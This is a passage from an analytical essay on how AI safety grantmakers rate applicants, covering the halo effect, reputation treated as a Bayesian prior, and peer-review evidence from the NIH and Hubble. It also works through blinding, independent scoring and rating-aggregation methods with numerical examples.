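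The rejection letters support the complaint about informality. Open Philanthropy's letter questioned the group's "political aptitudes" without explaining how it had judged them. Longview praised the group's work but said it had more promising options. One SFF recommender admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me", which may have been sensible for someone who didn't know Washington.

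The funders did have some criteria. Open Philanthropy published a list that included an applicant's track record, strategic judgment and cost-effectiveness, but said it weighed them holistically. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold. The critic objected that a single number didn't show the reasons behind it.

The critic sent the five funders an advance copy and received several factual corrections, but none that changed the main point. Individual grantmakers defended their methods in conversation. One at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said his fund deliberately used managers with different principles. Another had once suggested estimating how much each project reduced the chance of catastrophe, but had come to think such estimates were too difficult and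 that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgment. A third worried that groups would game any published target. If a funder counted meetings with congressional staff, for example, groups could arrange hundreds of useless ones.

The critic replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total if it gave written reasons. He had helped to run a similar scoring system for homelessness services, in which a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He argued that raters would have to lie to inflate a favourite's score, and that most charity workers would hate to do that.

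A rubric should do most to reduce the halo effect on items that anyone can count, such as apartments, meetings or published papers. It would do less for "strategic judgment", on which a rater could honestly give a famous founder full marks, because people can be unaware of the effect. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment weren't lying when they denied that it had influenced their ratings.

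### Does the field overrate founders?

Ryan Kidd, who helps to run the research training programme MATS, argued in 2025 that the field undervalued founders and people who build up the field, compared with researchers and prolific writers, and that this drove potential founders away. He acknowledged that he was both a founder and a field-builder. If he is right, founding an organisation doesn't bring high status, which suggests that raters don't simply favour founders.

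Several people disagreed. One replied that founding an organisation already brought fairly high status, at least once it seemed to have momentum. Habryka thought that the best organisations came from people who had also written a lot and come to understand the problem well. Another commenter agreed that the field undervalued building things, and said people instead won status by posting on LessWrong and getting through Anthropic's hiring process.

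These opinions are consistent if raters reward a person's existing reputation rather than the job of founder. A well-known researcher who starts a group would then get a higher rating than an unknown person with the same plan, even if founders in general get too little credit. Since Kidd wrote, Coefficient has also begun to look for founders. Manifund reports that Coefficient launched a call in September 2026 for people to start new AI safety organisations, with grants from $200,000 to over $200 million. The call shows that Coefficient wants more founders, but not whether reviewers will favour famous ones.

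The replies to Kidd also show how lab preferences could indirectly affect a rating. Kidd said that MATS had raised its standard with every cohort, and cited mentors' ratings, job placements and a coding test. Habryka thought that the typical participant had become worse, and that half of participants couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who had attended two cohorts, four apart, thought the later one was slightly weaker overall but had fewer very weak participants. Kidd and Habryka were partly measuring different things. If labs do much of the hiring, a score based on placements will partly reflect what labs want from new staff.

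### Money from labs and their staff

Raters' interests may also align with the labs' because labs and their employees supply some of the field's money. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, or about 14% of the total from the thirteen funders it covers. The foundation had said only that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", its programme that includes safety. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the team that makes these grants. By November the foundation had not published a list of the grants or a way to apply, so outsiders can't yet check whether it favours groups friendly to OpenAI.

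Labs also jointly fund outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn, back the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, worth over $10 million. A separate institute administered the fund at first, but when that institute announced its closure in 2025, the Forum, which is the companies' own industry body, took over.

Lab employees could become a much larger source of funding. Mowshowitz expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Habryka told Chen that he wanted lab staff with equity to be able to give through his platform. He also said that wealthy donors tend to put someone they already know in charge of their giving, because they find it hard to trust a stranger with that much money. If lab employees do the same, many will choose colleagues and friends to manage their donations.

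Evaluators would then have a financial reason to stay on good terms with lab staff. At Lightcone Commons' usual 2% fee, an evaluator would earn $100,000 if a lab employee gave $5 million on their advice. An evaluator who called the lab reckless might lose that fee. But some employees may want to fund their employer's critics, and nobody has shown that evaluators soften their opinions to attract donors.

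Habryka suspects that something similar already happens with Longview, which advises wealthy donors. He told Chen that many effective altruists endorse it strongly because they fear the money might otherwise not go to charity. He was planning a competing platform at the time, and such motives are hard to verify. But endorsements made out of that fear would be weak evidence that Longview's advice is good, however many people repeated them.

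The Astralis Foundation avoids part of the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. Manifund reports that Astralis pools money from well over a dozen donors, none of whom dominates, and had still raised over $60 million in 2026 as of August. As described, the rule doesn't exclude people who only invest in AI companies, and the foundation's advisers may still have friends at the labs.

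In October 2026, Coefficient announced that, by default, it and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, would give any shares they acquired by investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient has no financial interest in companies that its policy grants might affect. This removes one reason to go easy on those companies. Coefficient may still want the shares to do well for the charity's sake, and the policy does not address friendships or marriages.

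## When is reputation good evidence?

A rater who ignores a group's reputation throws away evidence. She can't learn much from an application in nine minutes, but the group's founder may have spent years on earlier projects, and many people may have seen how they went. If those projects went well, the next one is more likely to go well too.

### Combining a track record with a fresh reading

Suppose a rater has two estimates of a group's quality, *m* from the group's track record and *y* from her own reading of the application. The errors in the two estimates are unrelated to each other and average zero over many groups. The error variance is *v* for *m* and *s* for *y*.

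The *precision* of an estimate is 1 divided by its error variance. To combine the two estimates as accurately as possible, she should weight each by its precision:

*combined estimate* = (*m*/*v* + *y*/*s*) / (1/*v* + 1/*s*)

The combined estimate has an error variance of 1 / (1/*v* + 1/*s*), which is lower than both *v* and *s*. The group's reputation is the *prior* here, meaning what someone believes before seeing new evidence.

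Suppose an established group's track record suggests a rating of 7 out of 10, with an error variance of 1. A rater reads the group's application quickly and thinks it deserves a 4, with an error variance of 3. If she weights each estimate by its precision (1 divided by its error variance), the track record gets three-quarters of the weight and the combined estimate is 6.25. Its error variance is 0.75, compared with 3 if she had used only her reading.

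Suppose an unknown group sends in an equally weak application. She knows only that such groups average 5, with a variance of 4, so the same formula gives 4.4. She has scored two equally weak applications almost two points apart, and she was right to, because she had better evidence about one of the groups.

She doesn't need to know exactly how reliable the reputation is. If she keeps giving it three-quarters of the weight, she will do better than a rater who ignores it as long as its true error variance is below 5, five times what she assumed. This is a strong argument for using reputation when the work itself is hard to judge.

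The argument depends on the two errors being unrelated, and a halo effect would make them related. If the founder's name had already raised her reading from 4 to 5, the combined estimate would be 6.5. She would have counted the reputation twice, once while reading and again while combining.

### What reviewers know that a CV doesn't show

A donor needs raters only if their judgments add useful evidence beyond an applicant's reputation. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) tested whether expert reviewers add anything to a CV, using 137,215 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Committees of scientists had scored every application. The better-scored applications did better, and the money itself can't explain the difference because all of them won funding.

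Li and Agha compared grants that the same committee had judged in the same year. When the score was one standard deviation worse, the resulting papers received 19.6% fewer citations. Accounting for the applicant's earlier papers and citations reduced the difference to 15.2%. Adding career stage, earlier grants, institution, gender and ethnicity reduced it only to 14.8%, so the applicant's CV did not explain most of what the scores predicted.

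Citations are an imperfect test, because a famous scientist may attract them whatever the quality of the work. Li and Agha control for many signs of prestige but can't control for all of them. Patents that build on the research are a useful check, because private firms hold most of them and have less reason to care about a scientist's standing. A worse score also went with about 14% fewer of these patents.

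The scores were still little help in predicting how any single grant would turn out. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43 citations, and the standard deviation was 574. In 2016, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed 102,740 of the grants and found extremely small differences in output between better-scored and worse-scored ones. According to Lab Manager, they concluded that the review system was flawed. With over 100,000 grants, researchers can detect a small average advantage even if it hardly helps to choose between two good applications. Nobody could detect an advantage that small among the 115 grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, even if they could measure how much each grant reduced risk.

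A rater's own record seems to be some guide to whether a donor can trust their judgment. Makany and Zinovyeva (2026), in *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, studied Italy's system for qualifying professors, which draws committee members at random from a pool of volunteers. Replacing an average member with one whose publication record was one standard deviation stronger made the committee slightly stricter. The candidates it approved for associate professor were also about one percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, from a base of 17%.

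The candidates rejected by better-published evaluators had fewer later citations than those rejected by other evaluators. If the better-published evaluators had only been stricter, their approved group would have been stronger, but so would their rejected group, because it would have included more good candidates. They therefore ranked candidates more accurately, at least as measured by later citations.

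Part of the benefit came from the other members, who wrote longer reports and moved towards the stronger researcher's criteria. That probably helped in Italy, but it also made their judgments less independent. If a respected evaluator in AI safety used mistaken criteria, colleagues might adopt them just as readily.

### Knowing the work and knowing the person

Raters who are close to a group may know more about it and also want it to succeed. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, tried to separate these effects at the NIH, counting a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH rules already barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues from taking part, so this closeness is mostly intellectual.

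Good scientists get cited more, so Li couldn't simply compare applicants whom reviewers had cited with those they hadn't. Instead, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent committee members. Permanent members do more of the work and have more influence than temporary ones. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the comparison in detail.

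Each additional permanent committee member who had cited an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias. But committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when a permanent member knew the area.

To measure the quality of rejected applications, Li looked for papers on the same topic that the applicants published soon afterwards, which worked because NIH applicants have often nearly finished the work they propose. Li estimated that removing the influence of closeness would lower the quality of funded research, measured by citations and publications, by 2% to 3%. In the published version, Li concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the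 best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li added that the bias still matters, because a field that looks like a club may put newcomers off.

An evaluator's support seems to be weaker evidence of quality when the evaluator has close personal ties to the candidate. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2015) studied Spanish promotion exams with randomly assigned evaluators. Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate as much as an extra standard deviation of research output. Candidates promoted with such a connection had weaker research records than other successful candidates, both before and after the exam. A looser tie, such as an evaluator who had once sat on the candidate's thesis committee, helped only a quarter as much, and candidates promoted with that kind of tie were later more productive than others who won promotion.

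A funder could therefore exclude an applicant's friends, partners and close collaborators while keeping raters who know the work. This is harder in AI safety than at the NIH, because the people who know a group's work best have often shared an office or a house with its staff. Excluding them is also a greater loss when there are only twelve recommenders.

### When prestige runs ahead of the work

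The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for equally good work, which he called the *Matthew effect*. He also pointed out that prizes exaggerate small differences. The French Academy has only forty seats, so the forty-first best candidate misses out despite being almost as good as the fortieth.

Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, measured what happens to citations of a scientist's existing papers after a prestigious appointment. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints biomedical researchers as investigators and funds their work. The money might improve their later papers, so Azoulay and colleagues looked only at papers published before the appointment. They matched each one with a paper by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not the appointment. Both papers came from the same journal and year and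 had nearly the same citation history up to the appointment.

Overall, the appointment made only a small and short-lived difference. The effect was clearest for papers published in the year before the appointment. They gained 24 extra citations over ten years, while the matched papers averaged 68 citations in total. That gain would move a typical paper from the 72nd to the 81st percentile.

Among these recent papers, the gain was about twice as large in less prestigious journals as in more prestigious ones. It was also larger for papers that covered newer topics or drew on several fields. Readers apparently relied more on the author's standing when they had less to judge the paper by. This is consistent with the precision formula, which gives less weight to a noisier reading. But the papers had not changed, and readers could already see the author's record, so the appointment should have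 affected their opinion only if they learned something new from it.

Much AI safety research is also new and draws on several fields, so a prestigious appointment or grant may influence its readers more than the small overall effect suggests. But Azoulay and colleagues measured citations by thousands of readers, and a few evaluators who study a group closely might behave differently.

### How one grant leads to the next

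Good ratings bring a group money, which pays for staff and research. The research makes the group better known, and the next raters take its fame into account. Some of that fame is deserved, so a simple comparison of funded and unfunded groups can't show how much one lucky rating helps.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch researchers who had barely won or barely missed an early-career grant of €250,000. Their scores were so close that winning was almost a matter of luck. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further grant money as the near-winners, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to be full professors by 2018 (28% compared with 19%).

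The first grant made no detectable difference to how much the winners published or how often others cited them, but it did make them more likely to apply for another grant. About 59% of the narrow winners later applied for a mid-career grant and 26% won one, compared with 40% and 10% of the near-winners.

These figures imply that about 44% of the winners who applied again succeeded, compared with 25% of the near-winners who did. If the near-winners had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15% would have won a mid-career grant, closing only about 30% of the gap. The first grant may have impressed later reviewers, or it may have given the winners time to write a better proposal.

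A larger replication casts doubt on the idea that early grants impressed reviewers. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* covers 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Near the funding line, 20% of early winners and 18% of early losers won a later grant, a much smaller gap than in the Netherlands. In its statistical model, an early grant made people more likely to apply again but did not raise their later review scores. The data cover only repeat applications to the same funder, so they can't show whether early grants impressed other funders.

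Early luck could matter more for AI safety groups than for university researchers, even if no rater is impressed by earlier grants. A non-profit that misses a grant may have to close, as the Center for AI Policy did, while a university researcher usually keeps a salary and goes on publishing.

Raters have more chances to notice that they overrated a group than that they underrated one. Suppose two groups each deserve a 5, but by chance one gets a 6 and the other a 4, and only the first gets funding. A year later, raters can look at the first group's work and perhaps lower its score. If the second group has closed, it can't produce new work that would show its 4 was too low.

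Track records are also harder to compare when groups have had different budgets. A group that spent $1 million and published ten good papers has a longer list than one that spent $200,000 and published four, but the second group produced twice as many papers per dollar. A rater who looks only at the lists may give the first group credit for having received more money.

### Counting a reputation twice

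Even an accurate reputation can cause problems when a donor pools several ratings. Suppose ten raters assess the established group from the earlier example. Its reputation suggests a 7, with an error variance of 1. Each rater's own reading has an error variance of 3, the raters' errors are unrelated, and the ten readings average 4.

Each rater sensibly gives the reputation three-quarters of the weight. Averaging the ten scores cancels most of the errors in the raters' readings, but the reputation keeps its three-quarters weight because it is the same in all ten scores. The donor has also heard that the group is good, and averages the panel's score with the 7 suggested by its reputation.

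| What the donor uses | Estimate | Weight on reputation | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten readings, without the reputation | 4.0 | 0% | 0.30 |
| Ten readings, plus the reputation once | 4.7 | 23% | 0.23 |
| Ten scores that each include the reputation | 6.25 | 75% | 0.58 |
| The same ten scores, plus the reputation again | 6.6 | 88% | 0.77 |

Any one of these raters could have reached an error variance of 0.75 alone. The donor consulted ten of them but, by adding the reputation again, ended up with a slightly less accurate estimate than one could have given. Even without that step, the ten scores carry only as much information as 1.3 independent scores, because their errors have a correlation of 0.75.

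None of the raters made a mistake. Reputation should get 75% of the weight when it is combined with one hurried reading, but only 23% when it is combined with ten. Raters should therefore blend reputation into their scores if they are deciding alone, but not if a donor will pool their scores with others.

Real readings share some errors too, which makes them weaker evidence and increases the weight reputation should get. If the errors in the ten readings had a correlation of 1/3 with one another but none with the reputation's error, reputation should get 55% of the weight, which is still less than the ten blended scores would give it.

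A donor who knew the weights could remove the reputation's effect afterwards. Subtracting three-quarters of 7 from 6.25 and dividing the result by one-quarter gives the original 4. But raters seldom know how much weight they gave to a reputation, and they may each have heard a different version of it.

In the S-process, the same curve can guide one recommender's decision and be averaged with other recommenders' curves. A recommender who spends a share of the money according to her own curve is deciding largely alone, so she has good reason to include a group's reputation. But the fund's Synthetic Mean Recommender averages everyone's curves, so it also pools the judgments of reputation included in them. An outside donor does something similar by treating several recommenders' support as separate reasons to give.

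### How much feedback stands behind a reputation?

Reputations are most informative when people have earned them through results that others could check. In the example, the group's reputation had an error variance of 1. That reputation might be based on four past projects, each of which indicated the group's quality with an error variance of 4. If those errors were unrelated, averaging the four would reduce the variance to 1.

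If nobody could check the results, the reputation would rest on people's opinions of the projects. The same people may have judged all four and liked them for the same mistaken reason. With an error correlation of 0.5 between the projects, the error variance of the reputation would be 2.5. The weight it should get against a single reading would fall from 75% to 55%, and the combined estimate would fall from 6.25 to 5.6, even though the group would look equally successful on paper in both cases.

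In AI safety, funders can check whether a group delivered what it promised, so a reputation for competence or honesty can be well founded. A rater has good reason to use that reputation when judging whether a team will carry out its plan.

Without similar feedback on the risk itself, a reputation for choosing the right problems rests mostly on other people's opinions and on arguments that a rater can examine for herself. She could reasonably give a founder's record a lot of weight in judging whether the project will get done, and much less in judging whether it is worth doing. The halo effect makes those two questions hard to judge separately, because a founder who always delivers may also seem to have better judgment about AI risk.

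Even in biomedical research, Li and Agha found it too difficult to link grants to patients' health and survival, so they counted papers, citations and patents instead. An AI safety funder could run a similar test by checking whether its old ratings predicted which findings other researchers later replicated or used. If the ratings did, donors would have better grounds for trusting the raters' judgment of research quality, though not their judgment of which research reduces AI risk.

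## Which ways of collecting ratings keep them independent?

A donor who pools several ratings wants each one to reflect the rater's own reading of the evidence, so that a group's reputation counts only once. The donor can control what raters see before they score, when they talk to one another, and how their scores turn into grants. Asking raters to ignore reputation probably won't work, because people often don't notice a halo effect in their own judgments.

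### Hiding applicants' names

Astronomers compete for time on the Hubble Space Telescope by writing proposals, which panels of other astronomers rank. In 2018 the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the competition, began hiding applicants' names from the panels. *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021) describes the procedure. Applicants write proposals that don't reveal who they are, so they can't take credit for their earlier research. An observer sits in on each panel and steers the discussion back to the science if it turns to the applicants. Panellists read a separate account of the team's expertise only in a later round, and they can then downgrade a proposal.

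In the decade before the institute made proposals anonymous, first-time winners led about 5% of winning proposals. Over the first three anonymous cycles, the share rose to 30%. This is consistent with names having helped established astronomers, but the institute didn't randomise the change. More newcomers may have applied, since junior astronomers had told the institute that anonymity might encourage them to lead proposals. It was also too early to tell from publications whether the new winners did equally good science.

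The institute was originally concerned about a gap between men's and women's success rates. It first tried making names less prominent, such as by reducing first names to initials and listing each team alphabetically. Neill Reid, who had documented the gap, told Berkowitz that removing the lead applicant's name from the team list changed nothing. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, found that men's lead shrank from about 5 percentage points to about 2 after the changes began. But in four of the five later cycles they studied, the institute had only partly hidden the names.

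*(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (Aloisi and Reid, 2019) reports that women succeeded slightly more often than men in the first fully anonymous cycle (8.7% compared with 8.0%). Applied to Johnson and Kirk's counts of applicants, those rates mean that about 12 of 138 women and 28 of 351 men succeeded, so one fewer successful woman would have erased the difference. Men again succeeded more often than women in the next three cycles, according to *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024). That analysis found similar results for men and women at the XMM-Newton telescope, which had not hidden applicants' names, and found no strong case for hiding them.

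### Taking reputation out of the scorecard

The NIH made a milder change to how it reviews biomedical research grants. Reviewers still see who is applying, but for most applications due since 25 January 2025 they no longer give separate scores to the investigators and their institution. They score the importance of the research and the rigour of the methods from 1 to 9, then judge only whether the team has sufficient expertise and resources. If they think it doesn't, they must explain the gap. According to NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, the aim is to stop general scientific reputation from having too much influence. But expertise still counts towards the overall score, so a reviewer can give a well-known applicant a better overall score.

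*Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review* (Jacobson, 2026) reports the first results, from about 10,500 applications before the change and a similar number after it. The table shows how many standard deviations a reviewer's overall score moved when the score on one criterion moved by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.25 for significance, 0.09 for innovation | 0.46 |
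| Rigour and feasibility | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Expertise and resources | 0.05 for investigators, 0.01 for institution | 0.02 |

The weight on expertise fell, but it was already tiny. The weight on importance rose by a larger amount, probably because of a new instruction that the importance score limits how good the overall score can be.

Reputation could still have mattered substantially despite the tiny weights, because if a famous name led reviewers to rate the methods more highly, this analysis would count the effect under rigour. The old and new figures for expertise are also hard to compare, because reviewers now choose between two options instead of nine. A better test would check whether the gap in scores between well-known and little-known applicants narrowed after the change.

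An AI safety funder could easily copy the NIH's rule. Raters would judge whether a team could carry out its plan, without giving extra points for fame. The rule suits projects whose value lies mainly in the plan, but if a donor is paying for a founder's judgment over several years, a rating of "sufficient" leaves out much of what the donor needs to know.

### Why raters recognise the work

Blinding works less well when raters can guess the author. Shah analysed 451 reviews from a theoretical computer science conference. Reviewers said they knew who had written the paper in 24% of cases and had a reasonable guess in another 19%. AI safety is a smaller field, and its researchers often discuss drafts on the same forum. Specialists can recognise a project even without a draft. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* notes that preliminary data, study design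 and citations of an applicant's own earlier work can all reveal who the applicant is.

Imperfect blinding may still help. The manager of a NASA programme on ice and snow told Berkowitz that its research community was relatively small and that panellists often knew the applicants. Reviewers who knew an established scientist could overlook missing detail they would have criticised in a newcomer's proposal. After NASA began hiding applicants' names, reviewers across its programmes said they felt freer to concentrate on the science, even when they could guess who had written a proposal. This is only their impression, but anonymity at least makes it awkward to use an applicant's fame as an argument.

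A funder can hide who wrote a research paper, a policy brief or a set of course materials, but it can't hide an organisation in the same way. Raters can tell who is applying to run the ninth round of a training programme, and deleting the results of the first eight would remove some of the best evidence about the programme. A funder could have raters score two or three of a group's outputs without names, record those scores, and only then show them the full application.

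Shah's conference used a similar order for papers, and few reviewers changed their scores after seeing the names. Reviewers also rated their own expertise, and changed that rating in 17 of the 451 reviews. They tended to raise it when the author's institution fitted the verdict they had already given, for example when they had praised a paper from a highly ranked university. The link was weak (p = 0.03), but a funder that gives more weight to confident raters could let reputation influence its decisions again.

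### What hiding names costs

An NIH experiment shows the drawbacks of blinding most clearly. In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) tested whether blinding would reduce the gap in scores between Black and White applicants. They removed identifying details from copies of 1,200 old applications. For each application, three reviewers scored the original and three others scored the edited copy.

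Staff needed two to eight hours to edit each application and another two to four to check it. At that rate, 200 applications would take 800 to 2,400 hours, compared with the total of about 360 hours that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks of its twelve recommenders. AI models could probably do most of this editing today, and applicants can anonymise their own proposals, as Hubble applicants do. With either method, raters could still recognise the work. Even after careful editing, 22% of the NIH reviews correctly named the applicant or research group.

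Hiding names hardly changed the scores of Black applicants but worsened those of a random sample of White applicants by 0.25 points on the nine-point scale, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. The names may have created a halo effect that blinding removed, or blinding may have removed useful context. For instance, leading experts in a technique may have left out details of the method because they relied on their names to reassure reviewers.

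If scores fell because reviewers lost context, applicants would learn to include the missing details and their scores would recover. If scores fell because blinding removed a halo effect, they should stay lower. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the applicants had written for reviewers who would see their names. Taffe (2021) adds in *Blinding peer review* that the reviewers never met as a panel, so the results don't show how blinding would affect a discussion.

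Hiding names also makes it harder to spot bad actors. A rater may know that a founder misled an earlier funder, or that another rater on the panel is the founder's business partner. Some computer scientists oppose blinding partly because they want to look harder at papers by authors with a history of bad work. A funder could give these checks to someone who doesn't score applications but can stop a grant after the raters finish. That person would need to know the field's gossip without being swayed by it, which is hard in a small community.

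### Scoring before discussion

Raters can judge an application independently of one another even when they know whose it is. Each rater submits a score with written reasons before seeing anyone else's. The raters then read one another's reasons, discuss them and revise their scores, and the funder keeps both the original and revised scores.

At least three reviewers score each NIH application alone, according to the agency's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The panel then generally discusses the top half, and every member gives a final score. Separate first scores matter because discussion can introduce bias as well as information. In *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (2014), Reid found that the gap between men's and women's Hubble proposals was somewhat smaller in the initial triage, and inferred that much of it arose during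 panel discussion.

Suppose four raters give a group 4, 5, 5 and 8, then change their scores to 7, 7, 7 and 8 after a discussion. The average rises from 5.5 to 7.25. A donor who sees only the final scores will think that four people reached nearly the same conclusion. A donor who sees both sets of scores can tell that three raters changed their minds, and can read why. The higher average is probably the better estimate if the rater who gave 8 told the others that a government was already using the group's safety test. If she told them only that the founder was brilliant, the donor should stay closer to 5.5.

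Raters' written reasons for changing a score are as important as their first scores. A funder could ask each rater whether a revision came from a new fact, a better argument or trust in a colleague. Raters won't always know, but a revision with no fact or argument behind it is a warning sign of deference.

Software could enforce the order with little downside. *Lightcone Commons* says that the platform encourages evaluators to show their evaluations to one another, which helps them find mistakes. The platform could keep this benefit by revealing other people's evaluations of a project only after an evaluator has submitted their own. The organisers of the 2026 grantmaking.ai round considered hiding each reviewer's scores from the others, but decided against it for that round.

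The main drawback of separate scoring is that raters can't divide up the research. A recommender with nine minutes for each application saves time by asking a colleague who has already looked into it. If everyone must score everything first, many of the first scores will rest on a quick impression of the name. It would be better to let raters answer "no view" and leave those answers out of the average. Separate scoring also can't remove the influence of what raters heard about a founder before the round began.

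### Asking what each rating is based on

A funder can find some of the overlap between ratings by asking each rater what they read, whom they spoke to and whose judgment they are relying on. For example, the answers might show that twelve people's ratings of a group trace back to four main sources.

| Main source | Raters | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call with the founder's former colleague | 5 | 9, 9, 9, 8, 8 | 8.6 |
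| Founder's talk at a conference | 4 | 9, 8, 8, 7 | 8.0 |
| Close reading of the group's papers by one rater, whom another trusted | 2 | 5, 5 | 5.0 |
| Call with people who use the group's software | 1 | 4 | 4.0 |

The twelve scores average 7.4. If the donor instead averages the scores within each source and then averages the four results, the group gets 6.4. The plain average gives the former colleague five times the weight of the software's users. If raters who share a source also share all their errors, and the sources are equally reliable, the plain average is only as reliable as the average of 3.1 independent opinions. Counting each source once raises that number to four.

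The donor might go further and treat the colleague and the conference talk as one source, since both may reflect the founder's own account of the group. That would lower the rating to 5.8. This relies on the donor's judgment, and a donor who already dislikes a group could unfairly lower its rating by merging all the favourable sources. To prevent that, a funder could decide how to group sources before looking at the scores.

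Counting each source once can also undercount the evidence. Five people who speak to the same colleague may ask different questions, and one of them may check the answers against the group's accounts. Each then adds some evidence, though less than a rater with a separate source would. A close reading of the papers may deserve more weight than a conference talk.

Disclosure should reduce double-counting, as Enke and Zimmermann's experiment suggested. But raters can't disclose influences they have forgotten, such as a remark at a party two years earlier. They may also have promised confidentiality to a reference. In that case they could give the reference's name privately to an administrator, who would tell the donor only that raters 2, 5 and 9 had all relied on "source B".

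If disclosure shows that most ratings come from the same few people, a funder needs different raters. The NIH has limited how often the same scientists review and has recruited more widely. According to Jacobson, full professors fell from 73.5% of appointed committee members in 2019 to 45.5% in 2024. The NIH also found that the people who had served most often were disproportionately likely to have tampered with reviews. AI safety has far fewer qualified people to rotate, but a funder could still replace a few raters in each round.

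### Asking raters to predict one another's answers

Statistical methods can correct for some of the information raters share without anyone tracing its source. Each rater also has to predict what the other raters will say.

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published the *surprisingly popular* method in 2017. Raters choose an answer and predict what share of the others will choose it. The method selects the answer that is more common than the raters predicted, even if most of them chose another.

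Suppose 20 raters say whether a famous founder's group is worth funding. Twelve say yes and eight say no. The twelve know only the founder's excellent reputation, so they expect 85% of raters to say yes. The eight have also heard that the group's main result failed to replicate. They expect most raters not to know this, so they predict that 70% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 70%, or 79%. Only 60% say yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

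The method works here because the better-informed raters also know what everyone else believes. In theory, it requires raters to start from the same background beliefs, reason correctly from their own evidence and answer honestly. It also needs enough raters for the percentages to be meaningful. In Prelec and colleagues' tests, on topics such as US state capitals and skin lesion diagnosis, it made roughly a fifth fewer errors than a majority vote.

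Those questions had known answers. In AI safety, the same 60% and 79% could come from eight raters who oppose the group for a bad reason and know that their view is unpopular, and the method would still select "no". If none of the twenty knew about the failed replication, they would have no reason to expect disagreement, and their predictions would add no information. Raters could also game the method by predicting too little support for a group they liked, which would make its real support look surprisingly high.

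*Pivoting*, which Asa Palley and Jack Soll proposed in 2019, is for numbers instead of yes-or-no answers. Each rater gives a score and predicts the average score that the others will give. In its simplest form, the correction is:

*corrected score* = average score + (average score − average prediction)

The earlier example of the established group shows why this can help. Its reputation suggested a score of 7, while ten raters' own judgments averaged 4. Each rater gave the reputation three-quarters of the weight, so their scores averaged 6.25.

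Now suppose they predict one another's scores. They know that everyone has seen the reputation, but they don't know what the others thought of the application. A rater's best guess about another rater's reading of the application is her own final score, because that is her best estimate of the group's quality. Their average prediction is therefore 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 6.25, or 6.81. The corrected score is 6.25 + (6.25 − 6.81), or 5.69.

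This moves the average about a third of the way towards 4.7, the best estimate from ten readings and one reputation. The correction is only partial because it doesn't use the raters' weights, which donors usually don't know.

Pivoting assumes that raters know which evidence they share, that their other evidence is independent, and that they weight both sensibly. If admiration for the founder had also raised every reading by a point without the raters noticing, pivoting would not remove that point, because it would shift weight from the reputation to readings that contained the same error. Raters who assume that others agree with them would also make the correction less effective, because their predictions of others' scores would equal their own scores.

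Both methods would be quick to try, since a prediction takes a few seconds. A funder could first use them to choose which applications to look at more closely. If the predictions differ a lot from the scores, someone may know something that the others don't.

### One keen supporter or the average?

The same independent ratings can lead to different grants, depending on how a funder combines them. Suppose twelve evaluators rate a group out of 10 and the threshold for funding is 6. One simple rule is to fund the group if its highest rating reaches 6, and another is to fund it if its average rating does.

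| Situation | True quality | Scores | Keenest evaluator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most evaluators share an error in the group's favour | 4 | eleven 7s, one 4 | 7, funded | 6.75, funded |
| Most evaluators share an error against the group | 7 | eleven 4s, one 7 | 7, funded | 4.25, refused |
| One evaluator alone overrates the group | 4 | eleven 4s, one 7 | 7, funded | 4.25, refused |

When most evaluators overrate a famous group, it gets funded under both rules. When most underrate an unfamiliar group, one evaluator who sees its merits can get it funded under the keenest-evaluator rule but not under the average. A bad group also gets funded under the keenest-evaluator rule whenever one evaluator mistakenly rates it highly. The last two rows contain the same scores, so the donor can't use them to tell whether the lone supporter is right or wrong.

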